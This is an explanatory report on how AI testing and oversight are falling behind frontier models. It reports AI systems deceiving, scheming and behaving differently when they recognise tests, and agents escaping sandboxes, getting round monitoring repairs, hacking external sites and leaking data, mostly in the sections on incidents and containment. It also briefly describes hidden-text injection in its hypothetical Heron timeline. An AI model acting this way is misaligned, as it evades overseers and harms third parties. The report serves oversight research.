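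New tests often cost more to grade than the ones they replace. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found signs that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused mainly on those two fields, and warned that the same might not be true where answers are hard to check. If the tests that cost least to grade are also the first to saturate, testers have to move towards tasks that need human judgement.

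METR has started to do this. In one of its newer tasks, models designed tests for AI, and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments, less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed this move towards more creative tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks leave more room for models to improve, but if an expert needs an hour to judge each answer, judging 1,000 answers takes about six months of full-time work.

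### Results that go out of date

A test result describes one version of a model, with particular tools, instructions and safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 95% chance of leaving the result valid. After ten updates, the chance that it is still valid is about 60%. Real updates differ in risk, and a new ability to use the internet matters more than a small correction to the model's tone. But small risks add up, so a developer can end up relying on an old result without making any single change that obviously called for a new test.

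Test results can also become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. People may start using it in new ways, as they did with GPT-4o, or testers may find better ways to elicit its abilities.

Testers also need to recheck their own precautions, because a setup that was safe enough for earlier models may not be for newer ones, as AISI found with internet access.

### The measurement trap

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they will be judged start working towards the measure instead of what it was meant to represent. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco apply this to AI, describing a "measurement trap" in which a test becomes a target and so stops being a good test.

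Their clearest example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test was over. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but the company had adapted them to the test instead of cutting their pollution on the road.

AI developers can accidentally train a model on test questions. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included questions from several standard tests, and researchers found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. A high score might then mean that a model can solve a type of problem, or just that it has seen the questions before.

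Choosing a model by its test score can inflate the score, even if the training data are clean and nobody cheats. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints, and luck typically moves each one's score by about two points. If the developer releases the checkpoint with the highest score, that score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, and the model will probably do worse on new questions.

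A model's weights normally stay the same during a test and change only if the developer trains the model again. Gasser and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they argue that AI models learn from a test while taking it, with no human in between. But agents can adapt within a long run, as OpenAI's did when they tried to find out how ExploitGym scored them.

A test can also give low scores for the wrong reasons. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, rejected some correct solutions because its automatic checks were badly designed, according to an OpenAI report that *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. Scores on such a test may therefore stop improving because of flaws in the test.

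Gasser and colleagues think that replacing each test that no longer works with a better one is necessary but not enough. They also want oversight bodies to investigate why the test stopped working, since the reason may apply to the next test. For example, if a developer trained its models on tasks much like those in an old hacking test, new tasks of the same kind will soon stop working too.

### Models that recognise a test

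A driver who spots a police car may slow down, so the police learn little about how that driver usually drives. AI testers face the same difficulty when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that this increasingly affects tests for behaviour such as deception, especially when testers can see only a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo wants access to models' inner workings as well. As an evaluator, it would use this access itself, but its argument does not depend on its interests.

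Suppose a model behaves badly in a share *q* of situations when it thinks they are real. It recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in those. Testers will then measure a rate of

*q*(1 − *r*).

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 10% of tests, testers will see bad behaviour in 4.5% of all tests. If a later model behaves the same way but recognises 90% of tests, testers will see bad behaviour in only 0.5%. The later model looks nine times safer, although it behaves no better in real use.

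Passing every test is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate if the model can recognise tests. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of tests the model recognises. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.1% if the model never recognises a test, 1% if it recognises 90% of them and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, more trials do not lower the bound.

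The published measurements are too few to show how *r* is changing. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* reports that in OpenAI's research on tests built from real conversations, GPT-5 predicted it might be in an evaluation 10% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.1 did so 4% of the time. These rates may not apply to other kinds of test, and two models from one developer are not enough to establish a trend. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, and even when it does mention the test, its behavior may be no different.

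A model may also behave worse in a test than it would in ordinary use because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 may have done in Anthropic's hacking exercise. Testers who know only that a model recognised a test therefore cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse in ordinary use.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help. Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not holding back on purpose, and it also revealed many cases of cheating. But the method works only while models write out their reasoning in a form people can read and that reasoning reflects what they do.

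Many specialists also worry about this dependence on features that may disappear. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, universities and other organisations for *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute study. They concluded that current oversight relies on conditions that are likely to weaken unless developers act to preserve them. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that current methods still largely work, but that newer ones are not ready to replace them. The experts disagreed on several points, including whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave produce meaningful evidence. Their judgements about the future support the concern that testing will fall further behind models, but they are not measurements of that trend.

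### Reasons to think that testers can keep up

Better models can do some of the testing, such as writing attacks, grading answers and searching millions of transcripts. METR's review of GPT-5 shows that this can uncover behaviour that isn't visible in a score. If AI speeds up test-building as much as it speeds up model development, testers will not fall behind. In the earlier calculation, the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, so testers would need to cut building time from six months to about three.

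So far, AI seems to help more with running tests than with inventing them. Newsroom America reported that models had designed tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Meanwhile, AI may already be speeding up the development of new models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to three times as fast, and even at the lower rate, tests would become outdated sooner.

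Better safeguards make models harder to misuse, but they also make testing take longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across harmful biology requests on the first model, and more than seven hours on the second. A red team therefore has to search the second model for much longer before a failure to find a jailbreak is good evidence that the safeguards work. An hour without a successful attack would have been strong evidence of this for the first model but very weak evidence for the second.

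Some behaviour has also improved. Newer Claude models mostly did better in the scenarios that Anthropic built after its break-ins, though not equally in all of them. Testing would be easier if the improvement continued across many situations.

Tests written by experts may also last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that they were less saturated than other tests of similar age, although the different kinds of test varied too much in age for a clean comparison. Even expert-written tests may not last for years, though. One of the paper's examples was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, people could solve all of it, but the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The two models'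 scores on the standard version still differ, but both models gained most of the available points within eight months of its launch.

Another possibility is that METR's results exaggerate how fast useful abilities are growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as the tasks models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates predicted.

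If Naam is right, the dangers that depend on long, messy work may arrive later than METR's trend suggests. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's November rate, and the delay would be longer if models improve more slowly at real work. But METR's tests would not last any longer. Developers could lose the ability to rule out a danger with a test score well before the danger is real, and would then need slower studies of real work to show that their models are still safe.

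The evidence that testers are falling behind is strongest for ability tests whose answers a program can check. These tests are saturating quickly, and the measured doubling time has become shorter. The evidence is weaker for safety tests, because some safeguards and some behaviour have improved, and researchers have published few comparable measurements of evaluation awareness. Nobody has yet measured the gap directly by recording how long new tests take to build and how long they stay useful.

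### What catching up would look like

That record would be the most direct sign of whether testers were catching up. In the earlier calculation, a test is useful for 3.7 months for every month spent building it when the doubling time is seven months, but for only 1.4 months when the doubling time is 3.6 months. Testers would be catching up if this ratio of use to building time rose over several generations of tests. If it fell below one, a team would have to start its next test before finishing the current one.

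More precise measurements of the newest models would be another good sign. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end. A ratio of two or three for the best model, obtained before its release, would give a developer a much better basis for a decision.

Developers could compare how a model behaves in safety tests and in real use. If it misbehaved at similar rates in both, evaluation awareness would be less of a worry. They could also track what share of the serious problems found each year had shown up in a test before release. A rising share would be encouraging, provided that people were still searching just as hard for problems after release.

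Both comparisons need good information about models in use. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. They also list signs that a test is failing, such as sudden saturation, top scores that bunch together, and gains on the test without matching gains in the real world. Oversight bodies could check for these signs now, but they will have trouble checking the last one without better monitoring.

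## Do the findings change what developers do?

When outside testers publish a danger they have found in an AI model, readers can rarely tell whether the developer did anything about it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues found no specific public response from the developer to 86% of the significant risks that testers had reported. Developers may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, and a few documented cases show that tests can change a model or its safeguards. But the most drastic changes of 2026 came after models had escaped the environments meant to contain them.

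### From 1,120 findings to 25 responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

Many findings give a developer nothing to fix, so the researchers picked out the adverse ones. An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a credible safety hazard as defined in developers' own published safety frameworks. Developers have little reason to dispute definitions they wrote, but those definitions leave out harms that few frameworks cover, such as large-scale discrimination. The study therefore provides little evidence of how companies respond to those harms.

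Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these 179, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" response. The company had to have taken a concrete step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to have publicly described the step and explicitly linked it to the finding. A general promise to improve safety would not count, nor would a fix announced without mentioning the finding.

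| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant risks with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14% of significant risks |
| Significant risks without one | 154 | 86% of significant risks |

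Government action did not make up for the companies' lack of response. The researchers documented policymakers making some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### How much might companies have fixed in private?

A company may have good reasons to keep a repair quiet. Describing it could show attackers how to break an older version that people still use, or give lawyers evidence that the company sold a faulty product. The staff who fix a problem may also not know or care which outside report mentioned it first.

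Suppose companies fix a share *x* of the problems and publicly link a share *d* of those fixes to the finding. The researchers would then see a response to a share *xd* of the problems, which in this study was 14%. The table shows what share of the problems companies must have fixed for different values of *d*.

| Share of fixes that companies publicly linked to the finding | Share of problems that they fixed |
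|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Half | 28% |
| A quarter | 56% |
| One in seven | 98% |

The study cannot show which row is closest to the truth. If the 25 documented responses were real, companies acted on at least 14% of the significant risks, but the public record is not enough to establish an upper limit.

Some findings may also have concerned versions that had since been replaced. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. A fault in an early checkpoint might disappear in later training without anyone trying to fix it.

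Even if many of the findings concerned outdated versions, most of the rest would still lack a response. Suppose 54 of the 179 findings (30%) concerned versions that the developer had already replaced, and that none of the 54 received a response. Of the remaining 125 findings, 100 (80%) would still lack one. That share would fall to half only if 129 of the 179 findings were out of date. A new version may also have the same fault as the old one. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment, so the original testers may be unable to check whether the fault remains.

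The researchers could count only published findings. Testers who see a model before release often need the developer's permission to publish, so some problems that developers fixed before launch may be missing from the count. The same restrictions could also hide problems that developers didn't fix. Developers may also have had too little time to act on recent findings, since one from August 2026 was less than four months old when the study came out.

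Other errors would make companies look more responsive than they were. A company might credit outsiders for a change it had already planned, or announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The 86% figure is therefore strong evidence that the public usually can't check what companies did about a reported danger, but much weaker evidence that companies did nothing.

### Changes that followed tests

OpenAI repaired GPT-5.5's safeguards after outside testing, which seems to have prompted the change. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But the UK AI Security Institute was unable to test properly whether the final version worked, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim that the repair succeeded.

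In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic released a later version, in which it believed it had largely dealt with the problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made the same changes without Apollo's advice.

Developers also respond to findings from their own tests. When OpenAI internally tested a model designed for long tasks, the model often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI paused staff access and later published examples of what had gone wrong and how it had responded.

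The clearest example of a developer responding to a test result is OpenAI's handling of Astra, its model that reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, having previously required it only for training and evaluations. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and said that it meant stronger safeguards.

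OpenAI had announced in advance what a Critical rating would require, so outsiders could compare its response with its promise. But OpenAI had also set the threshold, run most of the tests and judged the results. Other promises are harder to check. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who has the authority to decide. The institute also urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitments that the company had weakened.

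### Changes that followed incidents

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face went much further than its response to any published outside test. It quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring.

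The pause was partial. When OpenAI announced it on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and the early evidence about Astra's hacking skills. The pause was therefore partly a response to a test, although the company had begun to halt risky work in its research clusters immediately after the attack.

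OpenAI's new monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A company would be unlikely to accept the extra computing, and weeks of delay, just for good publicity.

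The new controls still had a gap. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a flaw in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models.

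When the first signs of trouble appeared in July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed hacking tests, but the agents got round the repairs within days. OpenAI was more cautious in September, when it said that work would restart only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and red-teamed the system again. It ended the pause on 1 October and now has its strongest models test the containment continually.

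Public pressure may also have played a part. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer. In one, agents had found keys for accessing government data at the Department of Education. In another, they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried to hack an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI attributed the pause to the escape on 20 September.

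No government ordered either pause. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Other companies did not have to follow OpenAI's example. In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That argument looked weaker in September, when Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless in breaking into real systems.

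Incidents are probably harder to ignore than test results because they have victims and nobody can dismiss them as artificial. But the difference may look larger than it is, because a two-week pause after an incident is likely to be widely known, while a developer may never mention delaying a model for the same time over a bad test result. For instance, the public learned from court testimony that the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI had twice asked for delays.

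### Duties to respond in aviation and medicine

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. American regulations for aviation and medicines show what such rules can require.

| Duty | Aviation | Medicines |
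|---|---|---|
| Respond | The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation from accident investigators in writing within 90 days, and give reasons for refusing any of them | When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls for a new safety warning on a label, the company has 30 days to propose one or explain why it disagrees |
| Repair | The Federal Aviation Administration can order a repair, and nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply | The FDA can order the company to change the label |
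| Verify and follow up | Owners must keep records of the repairs, and the investigators track whether each response to their recommendations was acceptable | The FDA can require further studies after approval, set a timetable and fine companies that miss it |

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. They matter partly because anyone who refuses one has to explain why in public. If AI developers had the same duty, researchers could tell whether a company had fixed a problem, disputed it or ignored it. That would remove most of the uncertainty about the 154 missing responses.

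AI companies would need shorter deadlines than the 90 days that aircraft investigators can wait for an answer. Investigators can wait that long because a type of aircraft may fly for decades. If an AI company releases a major model about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues estimated, its next model could be almost out by the time it answered. A follow-up check would then have to cover that model as well.

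Someone also needs the power to act when an evaluation finds a problem. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluators should report whether a system meets set requirements and let others decide which risks require a regulator to intervene. SB 813, a California law passed in September 2026, lets the state approve evaluators but does not require developers to use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and add expertise, and leaves the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

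Companies have recently made firmer promises about hiring auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to do so by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A board that reviews an auditor's findings can order a repair or delay a release, but outsiders will only know whether it did so if the company publishes its response.

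## What could make oversight depend less on predicting failures?

A company can act on every finding and still miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Automated audits and embedded assessors widen the search but can miss such failures too. Other proposals assume that the tests have missed something. They aim to limit the damage an unknown failure can do before someone notices it, and to cancel old test results before they mislead anyone.

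### Widening access in steps

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small group and gives more people access only if nothing serious goes wrong. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) suggests starting with vetted users, expanding access as monitoring results come in, and not offering the model's weights for download at first. *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes also holding back fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks.

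The developer should decide before launch which results would let it widen access and which would make it stop. It also needs to know how quickly it can react. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, people have *N* conversations with it a day, monitoring catches a share *d* of failures, and the developer takes *L* days to act on the first alert. The expected number of failures before it acts is roughly

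1/*d* + *pNL*.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, monitoring catches 10% of failures, and the developer takes three days to act after the first catch. A trial with 10,000 conversations a day would lead to about 13 failures before the developer acts, compared with about 3,010 in a full release with 10 million a day. The developer doesn't need to know in advance what the failure will be, as long as its monitoring can detect it.

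A short trial can still miss the problem. In this example, the small group would produce one failure a day, and two weeks would pass without an alert about a quarter of the time. Vetted users may also behave differently from the public, and few of them will attack the model. A small trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o did not stop its release, because the users liked it.

OpenAI used a staged release for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, at the US government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview would test whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated searches for jailbreaks, and Fortune (2026) reported that human testing would continue for two more weeks. In the announcement, OpenAI promised wider access in "the coming weeks" but did not say what results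 would prevent it.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows what can happen without a gradual public release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June. Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new system for blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic could withdraw the model only because it ran on computers the company controlled, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

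Staged release also gives someone the power to choose who gets a model first. OpenAI shared the names of its GPT-5.6 customers with the government, which gave feedback. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that such arrangements are moving decisions about access out of open politics. Early users may also gain an advantage over competitors, and security staff elsewhere have to wait for tools that could help them. The post *Staged release* calls the practice less important than most other safety measures and almost unnecessary for a company that does everything else well, but says that probably no company does.

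### Turning failures in use into tests

Monitoring helps the next model only if developers turn what they learn from it into tests. OpenAI did this in 2026 with its model for long tasks, after staff used the model and found failures that its tests had missed. Individual steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence broke a rule.

After pausing access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

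OpenAI also found that models that improved on these tests behaved more safely in use. This is encouraging, but the company did not publish a catch rate, and it was checking its safeguards against failures it already knew about. Every team also has to apply the lessons. In the same month as this account, agents attacked Hugging Face during tests that OpenAI was not monitoring with its existing software.

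After noticing a new failure, a developer has to reproduce it and find out what else triggers it. The developer can then build a test from the failure, as it would from a successful red-team attack, and hold back some cases to check the repair. It should also run the test on its next model, because the repair may not carry over.

Few organisations have reliable ways to do the first part, noticing the failure. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, found that best practices, proven methods and even common terminology were still at an early stage. The report drew on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

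They divide monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Problems with human interaction came up more often in the workshops than in the literature, so researchers may have neglected them. That category would include emotional dependence, which is also hard to test before release.

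Participants described practical gaps in monitoring. Some did not know what to measure or how to respond when they detected something unusual. A developer may not know how people use its model inside another company's product. Detailed logs would help, but they can expose users' private information. Monitoring also costs money and needs scarce staff, and companies under competitive pressure may give it low priority. NIST (2026) listed how often to monitor as an open question when it released the report.

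Even good data may not settle whether a system has failed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both sides used the same data but different definitions of fairness, so a developer needs to set its stopping conditions before the data arrive. The paper also notes that a company repairing a system in use rarely has time to retrain the whole model.

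Under the EU Code, companies must tell regulators within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They have 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

### Reports from outsiders

Users and independent researchers try things that a developer's staff would not, but they may not know where to report what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Some forms had as few as seven fields, while one had 53. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same attack might work on the competitors' models. Someone who found such an attack might have to fill in a different form for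 each company.

The FLARE-AI system lets people send one report of a flaw in an AI system to many recipients. They first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For other flaws, it shows only relevant questions, and only six fields are compulsory. It then produces a report in a standard format that software can read. People can download the report or send it to a choice of developers, security agencies and public databases.

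Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers report real flaws through early versions of FLARE-AI. This helped them clarify confusing terms and add missing options. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. A system that sends out details of unrepaired flaws could help attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, though each recipient must still keep its copy secure.

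Outsiders also need access and legal protection. Under the EU Code of Practice, companies promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. An exception applies when a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

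Even when a report reaches the right people, they may disagree about how serious the problem is. Anthropic described the Fable 5 jailbreak as "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did, but the government treated it as a reason to restrict access. Anthropic later called for a shared way to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which would make such disputes easier to settle.

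### Results that expire

Developers can keep citing a test result long after it has stopped describing the model. Gasser and colleagues propose sunset clauses, under which a test becomes invalid unless someone regularly confirms that it still measures what it should. This would be one defence against the measurement trap, because at present a test usually keeps its authority until someone proves that it no longer works.

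Safety arguments could expire in the same way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument relied on the model's limited stealth and limited awareness of its situation. But developers want models to understand their situation better because this makes them more useful, so Google's ordinary work could undermine the argument. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

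A model can change the day after a test, so fixed test dates are not enough. Under the EU Code, companies choose trigger points for lighter tests, based for example on time, training or user access. OpenAI may update its risk report after further training, riskier use or a serious incident. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for documenting tests in which test makers state what would require them to reconsider a test. The table combines these ideas with lessons from earlier failures.

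| Event | Why an old result may no longer hold | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New tools, such as a web browser | The model can act in new ways | Behaviour with the tool connected |
| More autonomy or longer tasks | Each run has more chances to go wrong | Runs as long as those in real use |
| Further training | It can add abilities or weaken refusals | Abilities and safeguards |
| More computing per answer, or better prompts | The same model can do more | The most it can now do |
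| Many more users, or a new kind of user | Rare failures become common, and people ask for new things | Failure rates on realistic requests |
| A serious incident or a new jailbreak | An assumption was wrong | Every argument that used the assumption |
| A test leaks or becomes saturated | Its scores no longer mean what they did | A replacement test |
| Six months without any of these | Small changes add up | Whether the whole argument still holds |

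New tools matter even if the model's weights stay the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can depend on the software around it. Leading developers allow for this when they test for dangerous abilities, but not in the standard safety tests they report in model cards. Checks at fixed intervals can also miss improvements made between them. The AI company G42 promises reports on its most advanced models at least every six months. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 half marks for frequency and no marks for accounting for improvements made after the main training.

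Expiry rules would need to change if models started learning from each conversation, because there would be no fixed version to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) suggests logging what such a model learns and retesting it automatically once it has changed by a set amount from the version that passed. Nobody yet has a mature way to measure that change, but such models are probably some way off, according to the article.

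The case for expiry dates rests mostly on reasoning and precedents. For example, Gasser and colleagues cite FDA guidance under which companies plan changes to AI medical devices in advance and state how they will check them. The main drawback is the staff time needed for renewals. The review of Google's safety case took six people about a day a week each for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. If a company had eight such arguments and renewed each twice a year, full reviews would occupy more than five people full-time. Renewals should take less time if reviewers can reuse the parts that still hold, as the EU Code allows.

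An expiry date also does not correct an argument that was wrong from the start. Google had assumed that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to a case that involved no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software, which sent over four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

### One model's year

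Suppose a hypothetical company follows all these rules in 2027 with Heron, an AI agent for office work. The company's safety argument lasts six months. In the first stage, the company will stop if it sees any severe failure, or if it cannot show that moderate failures occur in fewer than five in 100,000 conversations.

| Date | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Tests cannot rule out that Heron would help a beginner make a biological weapon | Treat Heron as dangerous, add filters and keep its weights private |
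| 1 February | The filters pass their tests | Admit 2,000 vetted users, without web access or fine-tuning |
| 22 February | Monitoring finds three moderate failures in 200,000 conversations | Admit 200,000 users |
| 9 March | An outside researcher reports that hidden text in a document can make Heron send private files to a stranger. Staff reproduce this in 40 of 200 attempts | Switch off file access, warn other developers and write a test |
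| 30 March | The repaired model passes 600 hidden test cases | Restore file access |
| 20 April | No stopping condition has occurred | Release Heron to the public |
| 1 June | The product team wants to add a web browser and eight-hour tasks | Start again with 2,000 users for the new version, and leave the old one available |
| 11 July | The safety argument expires, and its main biology test is saturated | Add no users or features, and limit advanced biology to vetted laboratories |
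| 16 August | A new test is ready, and the filters pass it | Renew the argument for six months and lift the limits |
| 4 October | Further training greatly improves Heron's hacking skills | Hold back the update and assess it as a new model |
| 13 December | Heron's successor fails nine of the 600 file cases from March | Repair it before anyone outside the company uses it |

The decision on 22 February takes chance into account. Three failures in 200,000 conversations is a rate of 1.5 per 100,000, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.9, which is still below the limit of five per 100,000. If there had been five failures, the upper estimate would have been about 5.3, and the company would have had to wait for more data.

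Nobody at the company predicted the file leak. It affected some of the 200,000 users, but it might have affected millions after a full release. The public waited 11 weeks for Heron after the first users got it. If major models come out about every 110 days, that wait is about 70% of the gap between models. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to skip a stage, especially if its rules were voluntary.

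### Harms that leave no second chance

By the earlier formula, monitoring that catches 10% of failures misses nine on average before the first alert. This may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but one failure is too many if it helps someone release a pathogen. Even perfect monitoring would detect that failure only after the model had given the help.

Harm can also come before release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a dangerous model exists inside the company before anyone tests it, and that thieves could steal it or staff could accidentally leak it. Meta's LLaMA model had already spread without the company intending it. Staged public release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents behind it were running in OpenAI's own tests.

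Developers can use the same steps earlier, by limiting who uses a new model inside the company and what the model can reach. OpenAI's limited internal trial is an example. These limits reduce the danger from staff use, but anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

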